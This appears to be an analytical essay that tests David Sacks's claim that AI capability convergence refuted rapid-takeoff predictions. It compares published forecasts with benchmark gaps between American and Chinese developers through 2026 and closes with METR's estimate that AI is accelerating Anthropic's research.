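The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct*. According to Sacks, the doomers predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He writes that the leading models were instead clustering around similar benchmark scores, and that companies kept leapfrogging each other, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He adds that models were specializing in coding, mathematics or personality, whereas the theory called for one model that knew everything. He concludes that the predictions were wrong and that capabilities are more decentralized than many people expected.

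Sacks doesn't name anyone who made the prediction. Yudkowsky comes closest to making it, but he, like Good and Bostrom, was describing what would happen once AI was good enough at AI research to keep improving itself, a condition Sacks leaves out.

His account of the market is mostly accurate. Since GPT-4's release, the lead on Epoch's index had passed from one company to another six times. In August 2025, Google was 4.2 points behind OpenAI, Anthropic was 5.6 behind, and xAI's Grok 4 was within three points of GPT-5. Sacks also counted "5 major American companies vigorously competing on frontier models". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, couldn't tell which five he meant. If the fifth was Meta, it was 17 points behind, which is more than a year of progress. The seven developers that had been within six points of each other in July 2024 had since spread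 out, with the six behind the leader trailing it by an average of 9.1 points, up from 2.9.

Specialization is weaker evidence against runaway leads than clustering is. The feedback loop that worries people depends on skill at programming and AI research, so a model that was exceptional at those and mediocre at everything else would be enough to start it.

Sacks's remark about leapfrogging is correct as he worded it. If one company had achieved a rapid takeoff, the others could not have kept overtaking it. They did keep overtaking each other, so nobody had achieved one by August 2025, but hardly anyone thought somebody had. The leapfrogging would show that the theories were wrong only if they had predicted that the leader would be pulling away by then.

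He allows that the convergence might not last, writing that the race is "highly dynamic so this could change" and, near the end, that there is "no guarantee that this continues". But the only reversal he describes is a shakeout in which a few companies survive the end of the investment boom, which is the capital channel. He never mentions automated research as something that could end the convergence.

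Sacks also notes in the post that people still had to repeatedly give models context, prompt them heavily and check their output, and that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. This is a better argument against an imminent takeoff than clustering is, because it concerns whether AI could do research without people. It gets weaker, though, as models learn to work alone for longer.

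Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* points out that early leaders in technology often lose their lead, as when Google came to dominate a search market that had seemed settled. This partly supports Sacks, but Google has led search ever since, so a lasting lead can come right after a period of changing leaders.

### Srinivasan and Cowen

Sacks quotes the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who argues that because many models from "many factions" have converged on similar capabilities, we should expect a balance of power between different combinations of people and AI rather than a single dominant AGI that turns everyone into paperclips. The paperclips refer to a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal at any cost.

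Srinivasan's conclusion depends on capabilities staying similar after AI starts doing AI research, which is the point in dispute. It also depends on similar capabilities meaning similar power. Two developers with equally good models can have very unequal power if one has ten times as many chips, because it can run ten times as many copies. That matters little when the copies are answering customers' questions, but it would matter a great deal if they were doing research.

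Sacks adds that open-weight models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. The cost figure can be checked, but the capability figure is hard to interpret because no scale of capability has a natural zero. The average lag of 3.5 months reported by Epoch AI supports a similar point and is easier to interpret because it is measured in time.

Cowen's claim is milder than the title of his post. He was pleased with GPT-5, but thought it did not support the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian, "quite the contrary". He also found the replies to Sacks unconvincing. Cowen is probably right about the direction of the evidence, because a modest improvement is more likely if progress is gradual than if a takeoff is near. Most of the disagreement is about how much more likely it is.

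### The reply that it was too early to tell

Mowshowitz answered Sacks within days in *AI #129* (2025), complaining that Sacks kept declaring the doomers wrong "because the predicted consequences of things that haven't happened yet, haven't happened yet". He didn't specify which things he meant, but elsewhere in the issue he treated the use of AI to accelerate AI research as still to come.

Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, made the same point in more detail in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. McAleer thought chatbots were "starting to top out" while progress in automating AI research was steady. In his view, the benchmark that mattered was how well models could do AI research, and there "we are still in the early stages". He warned that progress might now be harder to see from outside. He may well be right, but outsiders would then have to rely on the word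 of companies with an interest in sounding close to a breakthrough.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond called GPT-5 a product release and noted that OpenAI had better models internally. One of them had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, using methods that OpenAI did not expect to put into public models before the end of the year. So the scores Sacks relied on may not have reflected a lead. But the Olympiad results show little sign of one either. According to *AI #129*, the AI systems that did well all solved the same five problems and failed the sixth, so the companies' unreleased models may have been clustering too.

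Mowshowitz added that a company with easy access to capital and an exceptional model for coding and research would have little reason to hurry a release that would help its rivals. Anthropic had gained revenue, investors and recruits by selling its coding tool, Claude Code, but its competitors could use it too.

The strongest version of the reply, that convergence before automation tests nothing, goes too far, and Mowshowitz doesn't quite endorse it. He considered GPT-5 strong evidence against very rapid scenarios and weak evidence for slower progress in general. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, called for only a tiny update. Anyone who had expected research to be automated by mid-2025 was wrong. User data, revenue and capital could have compounded a lead without automation, but they had not produced a runaway lead in more than two years.

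For automated research, the reply is sound if its supporters stated the condition in advance, but it would be much less convincing if they had thought of it only after the leaders failed to pull away.

### What the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 said about leads

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organization Forethought, was already online by April 2025. It examines what would follow from ASARA, Forethought's name for AI systems that can fully automate AI research. Soon after building such systems, a developer could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software might then produce still better software without any new chips. This argument does not imply that a lead would grow while people still do most of the research.

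Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, says more about rivals in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He expected AGI by about 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion in which automated AI researchers would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Lawfare quotes his claim that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage". According to the summary in AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, he thought a lead of even months could be overwhelming. This view is compatible with small lags, because he argues that a small lag would become dangerous.

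Aschenbrenner expected the gaps between developers to widen before automation. Until recently, developers had used much the same published methods, which let newcomers and open-source projects compete. Now that the best ideas were secret, he thought some companies would stall while others advanced quickly, and that open source would have a much harder time competing. He also warned that China could still compete, because American companies were so careless about security that they were practically handing over their secrets, and because China could build power plants and chip factories on an enormous scale.

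*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025, four months before Sacks's post. It is a fictional month-by-month account of a fast takeoff, led by a company called OpenBrain. The developers start close together, with OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. DeepCent is a stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other strong Chinese projects. Much of Sacks's post would also be an accurate description of the scenario's first year.

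OpenBrain then builds models to speed up AI research. With their help, its algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026 than they would without AI assistance, and three times as fast by early 2027. China stays close partly by stealing one of the models. In July 2027 the other American companies are only approaching the level OpenBrain's automated coder reached in January.

The lag in this runaway scenario stays at about six months, but at three times the normal pace, six months of progress equals a year and a half of ordinary progress.

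The table compares the forecasts with the record up to spring 2026.

| Forecast | Claim | Record to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Some developers get stuck while others race ahead | Half right: Meta and Mistral fell well behind, but nobody broke away |
| Aschenbrenner | Open source has a much harder time competing | Mostly wrong: R1 came within three points of the best available model, and open-weight models later trailed by about four months |
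| Aschenbrenner | China remains a serious competitor | Right |
| *AI 2027* | Other companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | Slightly too wide for the top American companies, which were within about three months |
| *AI 2027* | China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | Close: five to eight months in April |
| *AI 2027* | One company keeps the lead | Wrong: Google and OpenAI each took it in late 2025 |
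| *AI 2027* | AI makes the leader's algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026 | No visible acceleration in ECI scores |
| Both | After automation, a lead of months becomes decisive | Not yet tested |

Aschenbrenner was right about China, but apparently for the wrong reasons. DeepSeek caught up mainly through efficient engineering, a training method it had published itself, and possibly distillation. There is no public evidence that it needed stolen secrets. In an assessment that a commenter posted in the forum thread *How did Leopold do*, Anthropic's model Claude counted China's improvement somewhat in his favor, even allowing for distillation, but found little or no evidence of the huge Chinese spending he feared.

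The most informative miss in *AI 2027* is the 50% speed-up, because it is a prediction about partial automation. In the scenario, the leading developer gets this speed-up by early 2026, well before AI can replace its researchers. Results from the first half of 2026 could therefore test the prediction in a way that convergence in 2025 could not. Epoch AI's index rose at a steady pace over those months, although a speed-up confined to algorithms would speed up total progress by less than 50% and might not show in a few months of scores.

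Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, provided a more direct test. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says they are the tool accelerating AI research and that Anthropic's lead in them was especially strong. Yet OpenAI stayed close, and most people considered its GPT-5.5 to be on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. One likely reason the best research tool did not put Anthropic beyond its competitors' reach is that Anthropic was selling it to everyone else.

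Lambert had criticized *AI 2027* on other grounds soon after it appeared. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he argued that the scenario attributed too much of AI progress to technical skill, when the biggest driver in 2025 was probably fierce competition. If he is right, a company that got far ahead would lose some of the pressure that had made it fast, which would work against compounding. It is hard to know how strong this effect would be, since automated researchers do not need a rival to motivate them.

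It would be unfair to score every detail of *AI 2027* as a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and accepted that particular details could be unlikely. Its timeline matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. His median had moved later by publication, but the whole team still considered the chosen year one of the most likely.

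### How far convergence should change anyone's mind

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the evidence can change someone's beliefs. Suppose someone starts out thinking three hypotheses about leads in AI are equally likely: leads never compound, they compound only after AI research is automated, or they are already compounding through user data and revenue.

Next, estimate how likely the convergence up to 2025 would be if each hypothesis were true. Bayes's rule then gives the updated probability:

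updated probability = (prior probability × likelihood of convergence) / (sum of the same product for all three hypotheses)

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of convergence | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compounding | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Compounding only after automation | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Compounding already under way | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Convergence lowers the probability of the third hypothesis from one in three to one in eleven. It barely changes the odds between the other two, which move from even to 8 to 7, because both predict much the same thing for a period without automation. Even four independent years with these likelihoods would bring the odds to only 1.7 to 1, and the years are not independent, because the same few companies and the same methods of catching up persist from one to the next.

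The result also helps explain why convergence has not settled the argument. A sceptic who starts with 80% on no compounding and 10% on each of the other two hypotheses ends at 88% on no compounding. Someone who starts with 80% on compounding after automation ends at 85% on that hypothesis. The same evidence makes both more confident because it counts against a hypothesis that neither of them believed.

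The most debatable number is the 0.15 likelihood of convergence under the third hypothesis. It fits cases where data and revenue add more to the leader's advantage than copying removes. But the feedback could also be weaker than catch-up. If the hypothesis includes such cases, the likelihood might be 0.5, and the updated probabilities would then be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Convergence is therefore good evidence against compounding through data and revenue only if that compounding is strong.

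One could also dispute the 0.7. Someone who expected automation to arrive by 2024 and to make leads compound should have given convergence a much lower probability. They should now be less confident in that combination of beliefs, though convergence alone doesn't determine which of the two to give up.

### Whether the theory can be tested

A sceptic can reasonably reply that if believers can postpone the threshold whenever a lead fails to grow, no evidence will ever count against them. Their dates have moved. Kokotajlo's median moved later while his team was writing *AI 2027*, and his estimate for an automated coder, an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, later reached late 2029. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that he had moved that estimate back to an earlier date.

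Changing a date is less suspicious than changing the condition. Forecasters ought to revise their dates as evidence comes in, and they have moved them both earlier and later. The condition that AI must do the work of improving AI has been broadly the same since 1965, but it can mean several things. AI might write most of a company's code, run whole experiments unaided or replace the entire research staff. If AI wrote most of a company's code and its lead didn't grow, a believer could say that only replacing the entire research staff had ever counted.

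Sacks's position has a similar weakness. He wrote that things could change but did not say how large or lasting a lead would have to be to prove him wrong. His attitude to leapfrogging also depends on who is doing it. In 2025 he welcomed it among American companies, but in July 2026, after a Chinese model topped a coding leaderboard, he warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports.

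A fair prediction has to specify the threshold, the date and the result that would count as failure. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* does this for Anthropic's forecast of very powerful AI by early 2027. It lists what such AI should be able to do, including fully or almost fully automating AI research. If AI obviously can't do any of the listed things by the start of July 2027, the forecast has clearly failed.

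That tests whether automation arrives on time. A test of compounding also needs a prediction about what happens to the lead afterwards. For example, someone who believes leads compound could predict that once a developer shows that AI has at least doubled its researchers' output, its ECI lead over the nearest follower will grow by more than six points within 18 months, after allowing for any new advantage in chips. Six points is roughly the smallest change that would stand out from measurement error. In the simple model with a catch-up rate of 0.8, feedback of 0.8 or more would pass this test, but feedback of 0.4 would not. Someone who believes feedback is weak would have to specify a longer period in advance.

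A result like that would separate the first two hypotheses far better than convergence has. Suppose the probability that the gap widens after automation is 0.2 if leads never compound and 0.7 if they compound after automation. If the gap widened, the odds of no compounding would go from 8 to 7 in favor to about 3 to 1 against. If it didn't, they would rise to about 3 to 1 in favor.

Such a test may be possible soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a signed statement in which senior figures at the major Western developers say that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Redwood Research expects employees of AI companies to judge fairly easily whether AI can do their research, but warns that public evidence could come late if developers don't release their most powerful models quickly. A fair prediction about leads should therefore also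 commit the developer to publishing its internal models' scores, even if months later.

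## July to December 2026: near-parity, then a wider gap

Eleven months after Sacks's post, many people thought that China had caught up too. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model yet. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026), behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and GPT-5.6 Sol for seven.

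### The reaction to Kimi K3

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported awe among developers and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. In Arena's blind votes, people preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). K3 also tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". In late 2022, some experts had estimated it at three years or more.

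Moonshot itself claimed less, writing in its launch announcement, Kimi (2026), that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that there was a noticeable gap in user experience. It published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks test vision or agents' work, while none test cybersecurity, biology or long documents and few test mathematics. On FrontierMath, which Epoch AI ran itself, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. On the other hand, some of Fable 5's results are probably too low. When Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the answer counted toward Fable 5's score.

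The best evidence of K3's ability came from AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects with thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis keeps all of it private, so Moonshot could not have trained on it. K3 was rated 1543, just behind Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, was rated 816. K3's strong results therefore extended beyond familiar public tests, but it was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

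### Looking backward and forward from Kimi K3

Within days of the launch, scaling01 estimated how many months behind K3 was. The answers ranged from just over one month to 11.

| What scaling01 measured | Scale | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking gap, from the nearest American releases | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Backward-looking gap, from fitted trend lines | Artificial Analysis index | 2.9 |
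| Backward-looking gap, from the nearest American releases | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Backward-looking gap, from fitted trend lines | ECI | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking gap to Claude Mythos Preview, on Moonshot's own trend | ECI | 8.6 |
| Forward-looking gap to Claude Mythos Preview, on the trend of the best Chinese models | ECI | 11.0 |

On the ECI, K3 scored just above GPT-5.3 Codex and just below GPT-5.4 Pro, the nearest American releases. The trend lines give longer gaps because K3 scored above the Chinese trend, and fitting a line treats part of that difference as chance variation.

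The two scales give different results because they emphasize different skills. Agentic tasks and short programming tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and K3 was strong at both. The ECI gives more credit for hard mathematics, where K3 was weak. K3 didn't yet have an official ECI score, so scaling01 calculated a provisional one of 155.5 from the available results. Epoch later put K3 at 157.3, but Fable 5's score also rose by about two points between the two sets of figures, so the gap stayed at about five points.

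The forward-looking figures concern a stronger model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It had no ECI score either, so scaling01 estimated one from its score on a similar index that Anthropic runs. The estimate was 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. If Moonshot's trend of 13.8 points a year continued, it would reach 161 on December 23, 2026. The trend of the best Chinese models gave March 7, 2027.

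The 8.6 and 11 months run from April 7, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. From K3's launch in July, the remaining wait was a little over five months on the first trend and just under eight on the second. Both are only somewhat longer than the backward-looking gap on the same scale, so the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps differ less than they appear to in the table.

All of this is one commentator's estimate, and it depends on a converted score, a provisional score and the assumption that trends continue in a straight line. That last assumption matters a lot, since in scaling01's trend lines Chinese models overtake American ones in 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

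### Withheld and withdrawn models

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. It released Fable 5 to everyone on June 9. Three days later, as Lawfare recounts, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

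Withholding a model makes the follower's lag look shorter. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have about the same score. If a Chinese developer had reached that level on October 23, its lag would be four and a half months counting from Fable 5's release, six and a half counting from Mythos Preview's launch, and nearly eight counting from February 24, when Anthropic's staff already had a version of Mythos Preview. Public trackers would normally report the shortest of these lags.

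The effect on the capability gap was probably small in this case. In mid-April the best public models scored between 155 and 158 on the ECI, so Mythos Preview was perhaps three points above anything most people could use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro then came within about a point of it. The backward-looking gap did not change, because it depends on when American models passed K3's level, and public models had passed it before Mythos Preview came out.

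The June withdrawal distorted the comparison differently, because a tracker that goes by release dates ignores it and shows Anthropic leading throughout. In late June the best models available were actually OpenAI's, which were less than a point behind Anthropic's on the ECI. Rivals also couldn't distil Anthropic's best models or use them for research during the three weeks of the withdrawal, but K3's training was presumably almost finished by then.

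scaling01 suspected that the apparent catch-up was mostly due to American companies holding back their best models while the legal situation was uncertain. On this view, nobody would have talked about a catch-up if Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 had already been out. Both companies released those models by early September, which tested the idea. Seven weeks later, Moonshot's next model scored higher than either of them on the Artificial Analysis index as it then stood.

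### The scores in October and December

That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on October 23, releasing the weights on November 4. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever scored so close to the frontier. It scored three points below Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and the gap grew to 12 points. The American companies then released stronger models.

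| Model | October 23, old tests | October 27, new tests | November–December, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | not yet released | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not yet released | not yet released | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | not yet listed | not yet listed | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | 47 |

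In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. By December, the top ten models on the index included no Chinese models, and K3.1 Pro was twelfth, according to the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models pulled ahead again?", 2026).

The three American leaders, however, were within three points of each other. Google's position had changed the most. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked it seventh among developers, behind both Moonshot and Zhipu AI. So the autumn figures show a gap opening between a group of American companies and everyone else, with no single company far ahead of the others in that group. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the two models also led the ECI.

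Estimates for particular skills also showed followers lagging. In October, when the best open-weight model was Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Both estimates predate K3.1 Pro, which might have shortened the lags.

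### A short lag and a wide gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3, Raschka (2026) found a much less dramatic result: the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a newer scale designed for comparing models over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

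The three-month lag is consistent with the 18-point gap on the main index, because American models had only recently passed K3.1 Pro's level but had since gone well beyond it. On the Progress Index, which produced the three-month estimate, K3.1 Pro was also 31 points behind Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

The gap widened because the frontier rose faster from September. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Fable 5 scored at least 323, and Raschka treats Fable 5.1 as level with K3.1 Pro, at about 337. The frontier therefore rose by at most 14 points in the 12 weeks to September, and then by about 31 points in the next ten weeks. At the summer's pace, a 93-day lag would have meant a gap of no more than about 15 points, but by December the same lag meant a gap twice that size.

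A backward-looking lag also reacts slowly to a jump by the leader. When Fable 5.2 came out, K3.1 Pro was 69 days behind Fable 5.1, and the new model did not change that figure. The lag kept growing by one day per day, from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights to 93 on December 3. The jump will affect the lag only through how long followers take to reach 368. The lag at that level will have been three months if a Chinese model gets there in February 2027, or nine months if it takes until August.

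The Progress Index also provides a rough check on scaling01's forecast. The first American model to reach K3.1 Pro's level was Fable 5.1, so K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview. If the same holds on the ECI, a Chinese model reached Mythos Preview's level on October 23, six and a half months after Mythos Preview launched and two months earlier than Moonshot's trend had implied. Moonshot beat the forecast, but the American companies were about to advance again.

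Forecasts that the gap would close did worse. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the shrinking open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### New tests

One possible reason the gap widened between July and December is that AI had begun to speed up research at the leading companies. Several more ordinary explanations could also account for it, and they imply different predictions.

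The gap between the leader and K3.1 Pro grew by 15 points from October 23 to December. Nine of those points appeared on October 27, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the new version of its index. New tests would change the gap between the same models immediately and only once, so they could account for those nine points but not for the other six, which came in November with Fable 5.2.

The jump came from a few tests. The new version includes FrontierCode 2.0, which checks whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks. It also includes harder or cleaner versions of two older tests, a broad exam called HLE-Diamond and a set of physics problems called CritPt.

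| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests make up half the total weight and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test that stayed in the index.

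Some of the wider gap comes from how testers choose questions. The physics set originally had 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. If Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro could both solve all of those 30, they would score 78% and 69% on the full set, a gap of nine percentage points, compared with 16 on the remaining 40. Both sets are valid, but an index that keeps discarding easy questions will show larger gaps than one that doesn't.

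For the same reason, scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Kimi K3 had 57 points in July. By October, after earlier revisions, it had 44, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026). A chart joining K3's 57 in July to K3.1 Pro's 47 in December would make Moonshot appear to get worse, even though K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3 on the same tests.

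It is harder to tell whether the new tests exaggerated the gap or the old ones had hidden it. To make its index harder to game, Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests and answers from 20% to 40% in September and to 60% in October. If Chinese models had done well mainly by training for public tests, the gap should have widened as that share rose. It didn't widen much in September, since K3.1 Pro later came within three points of the leader while about 40% of the index was private. In October the two widest gaps were on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis doesn't describe either as private. The tests' difficulty and novelty therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as whether they were private.

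Qi thinks the change was reasonable, because long programming jobs and hard scientific problems now matter more than factual questions. Other evidence supports the change. CAISI had found a lag of eight months in the spring, using several new or secret tests, and *How far behind are open models?* had found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks. So a good part of the October jump probably reflected a gap that already existed. If so, the July figures understated the gap, and it grew less during the autumn than the published figures suggest.

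### Release timing

The December comparison uses a Chinese model from October and American models from November, which favors the Americans. If this difference in timing fully explained the gap, the gap would widen with each American release and narrow again with each Chinese one.

The year fits this pattern fairly well. Moonshot released K3 at a good moment, soon after the interruption to Anthropic's sales and before Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. K3.1 Pro again came close to the top, but three American companies then released new flagships before Moonshot could respond. One round of releases raised Google's best score on the index from 50 on October 27 to 62 in early December.

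Comparing followers on the day they release a model removes the effect of where they are in the release cycle. By Raschka's figures, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. By this measure, the best Chinese models were still converging with the frontier in early November, at least when the gap is measured in time.

Readers can soon test the timing explanation. Moonshot released K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro at intervals of 87 and 99 days, which suggests a successor around the end of January 2027. Before the American releases of November, K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader under the new tests. If timing accounts for the increase to about 18 points since then, the next Chinese flagship should bring the gap back to about 12 points or less. A gap still near 18 after that release would mean that something else has changed.

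One successful release wouldn't settle the matter, though, because American developers may release something at the same time. Tracking the release-day gap across several Chinese flagship models would be better.

### Chips and computing power

Chinese developers had less computing power than American ones throughout the years of convergence. A constant disadvantage should produce a roughly constant gap, as in the earlier illustration, where a tenfold difference in computing power was always worth ten points. If computing power explains the wider gap in the autumn, either the disadvantage grew or computing power became more important.

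There is some evidence for both. Qi writes that the United States has further tightened Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad. Qi also argues that training agents takes more and more computing power, because a model must attempt each task many times in simulated software environments before it learns. A company can design a more efficient network, as DeepSeek did, and still need the chips for those attempts.

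Moonshot was visibly short of chips for serving its customers. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, which relieved that shortage but didn't provide chips for training the next model.

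Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses to answer. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the new index at its lowest effort setting, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04. That is 23 points for about ten times the money, or nearly seven points per doubling. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and took 44 minutes. At the same rate, the extra spending would add nearly ten points, more than the difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The true figure is probably smaller, since extra effort usually has diminishing returns, but some of Anthropic's November lead may reflect a willingness to spend more on each answer.

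If chips explain the wider gap, it should grow gradually for all Chinese developers, and most on tasks that take a lot of computation. That fits K3.1 Pro's weak results on long scientific tasks, but not its first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which also tests agents. Moonshot also offset part of its chip disadvantage. By its own estimate, it got about 2.5 times as much from each unit of computing power with K3 as with K2.

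American open-weight models don't fit this explanation well. Amazon's Ergo was the best of them in December, and Raschka put it six months behind the frontier, twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro. Amazon runs some of the largest data centers in the world and faces no export controls, so access to chips evidently isn't enough to reach the frontier.

Nvidia's chips are not strictly necessary for a competitive model either. Gul (2026) notes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Gul considers it a strength that dozens of Chinese companies build good models, while only three companies compete at the American frontier. This may be a weakness in computing power, however, because it divides a limited supply of chips among many more developers.

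### Defences against distillation

In September Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had been extracting answers from Claude on an even larger scale than in the campaigns it reported in February. These findings are Anthropic's own, and the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. According to Qi, Anthropic then introduced technical measures to stop outside teams from collecting Claude's reasoning in bulk. Qi thinks people underestimate the consequences. Followers used to be able to use each improvement in Claude or GPT to train better models of their own, and the defences make this harder.

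The defences should slow the followers only after a delay, so they can hardly explain a gap that appeared in October and November. Much of K3.1 Pro's training was probably complete when the September measures began, since Moonshot launched the model only weeks later. Any effect should appear mainly in the models of early 2027. It should be largest at independent developers such as Moonshot, and in programming and tool use, the main targets of the February campaigns.

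The gap widened in November because the American scores rose while K3.1 Pro's held steady. The defences also don't explain that rise, since blocking distillation does not make Fable 5.2 better than its predecessor.

The effect may be hard to see even after it begins. In the simple model from the first section, halving the catch-up rate from 0.8 to 0.4 widens a 7.5-point ECI gap by only 1.4 points in the first six months. A change has to exceed about six points to stand out from measurement error, so a developer that lost half its ability to learn from the leader would look much the same on the charts well into 2027.

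## 2026: AI does part of AI research, and who gains from it

New tests, release dates and chips can explain much of the gap that opened in the autumn of 2026. Sacks's critics had instead been waiting for AI to start speeding up AI research at the leading companies. By November there was good evidence that this had begun, at least at Anthropic, but the evidence that it helps leaders more than followers is much weaker.

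### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment inside the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's AI for the work.

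Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with results that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

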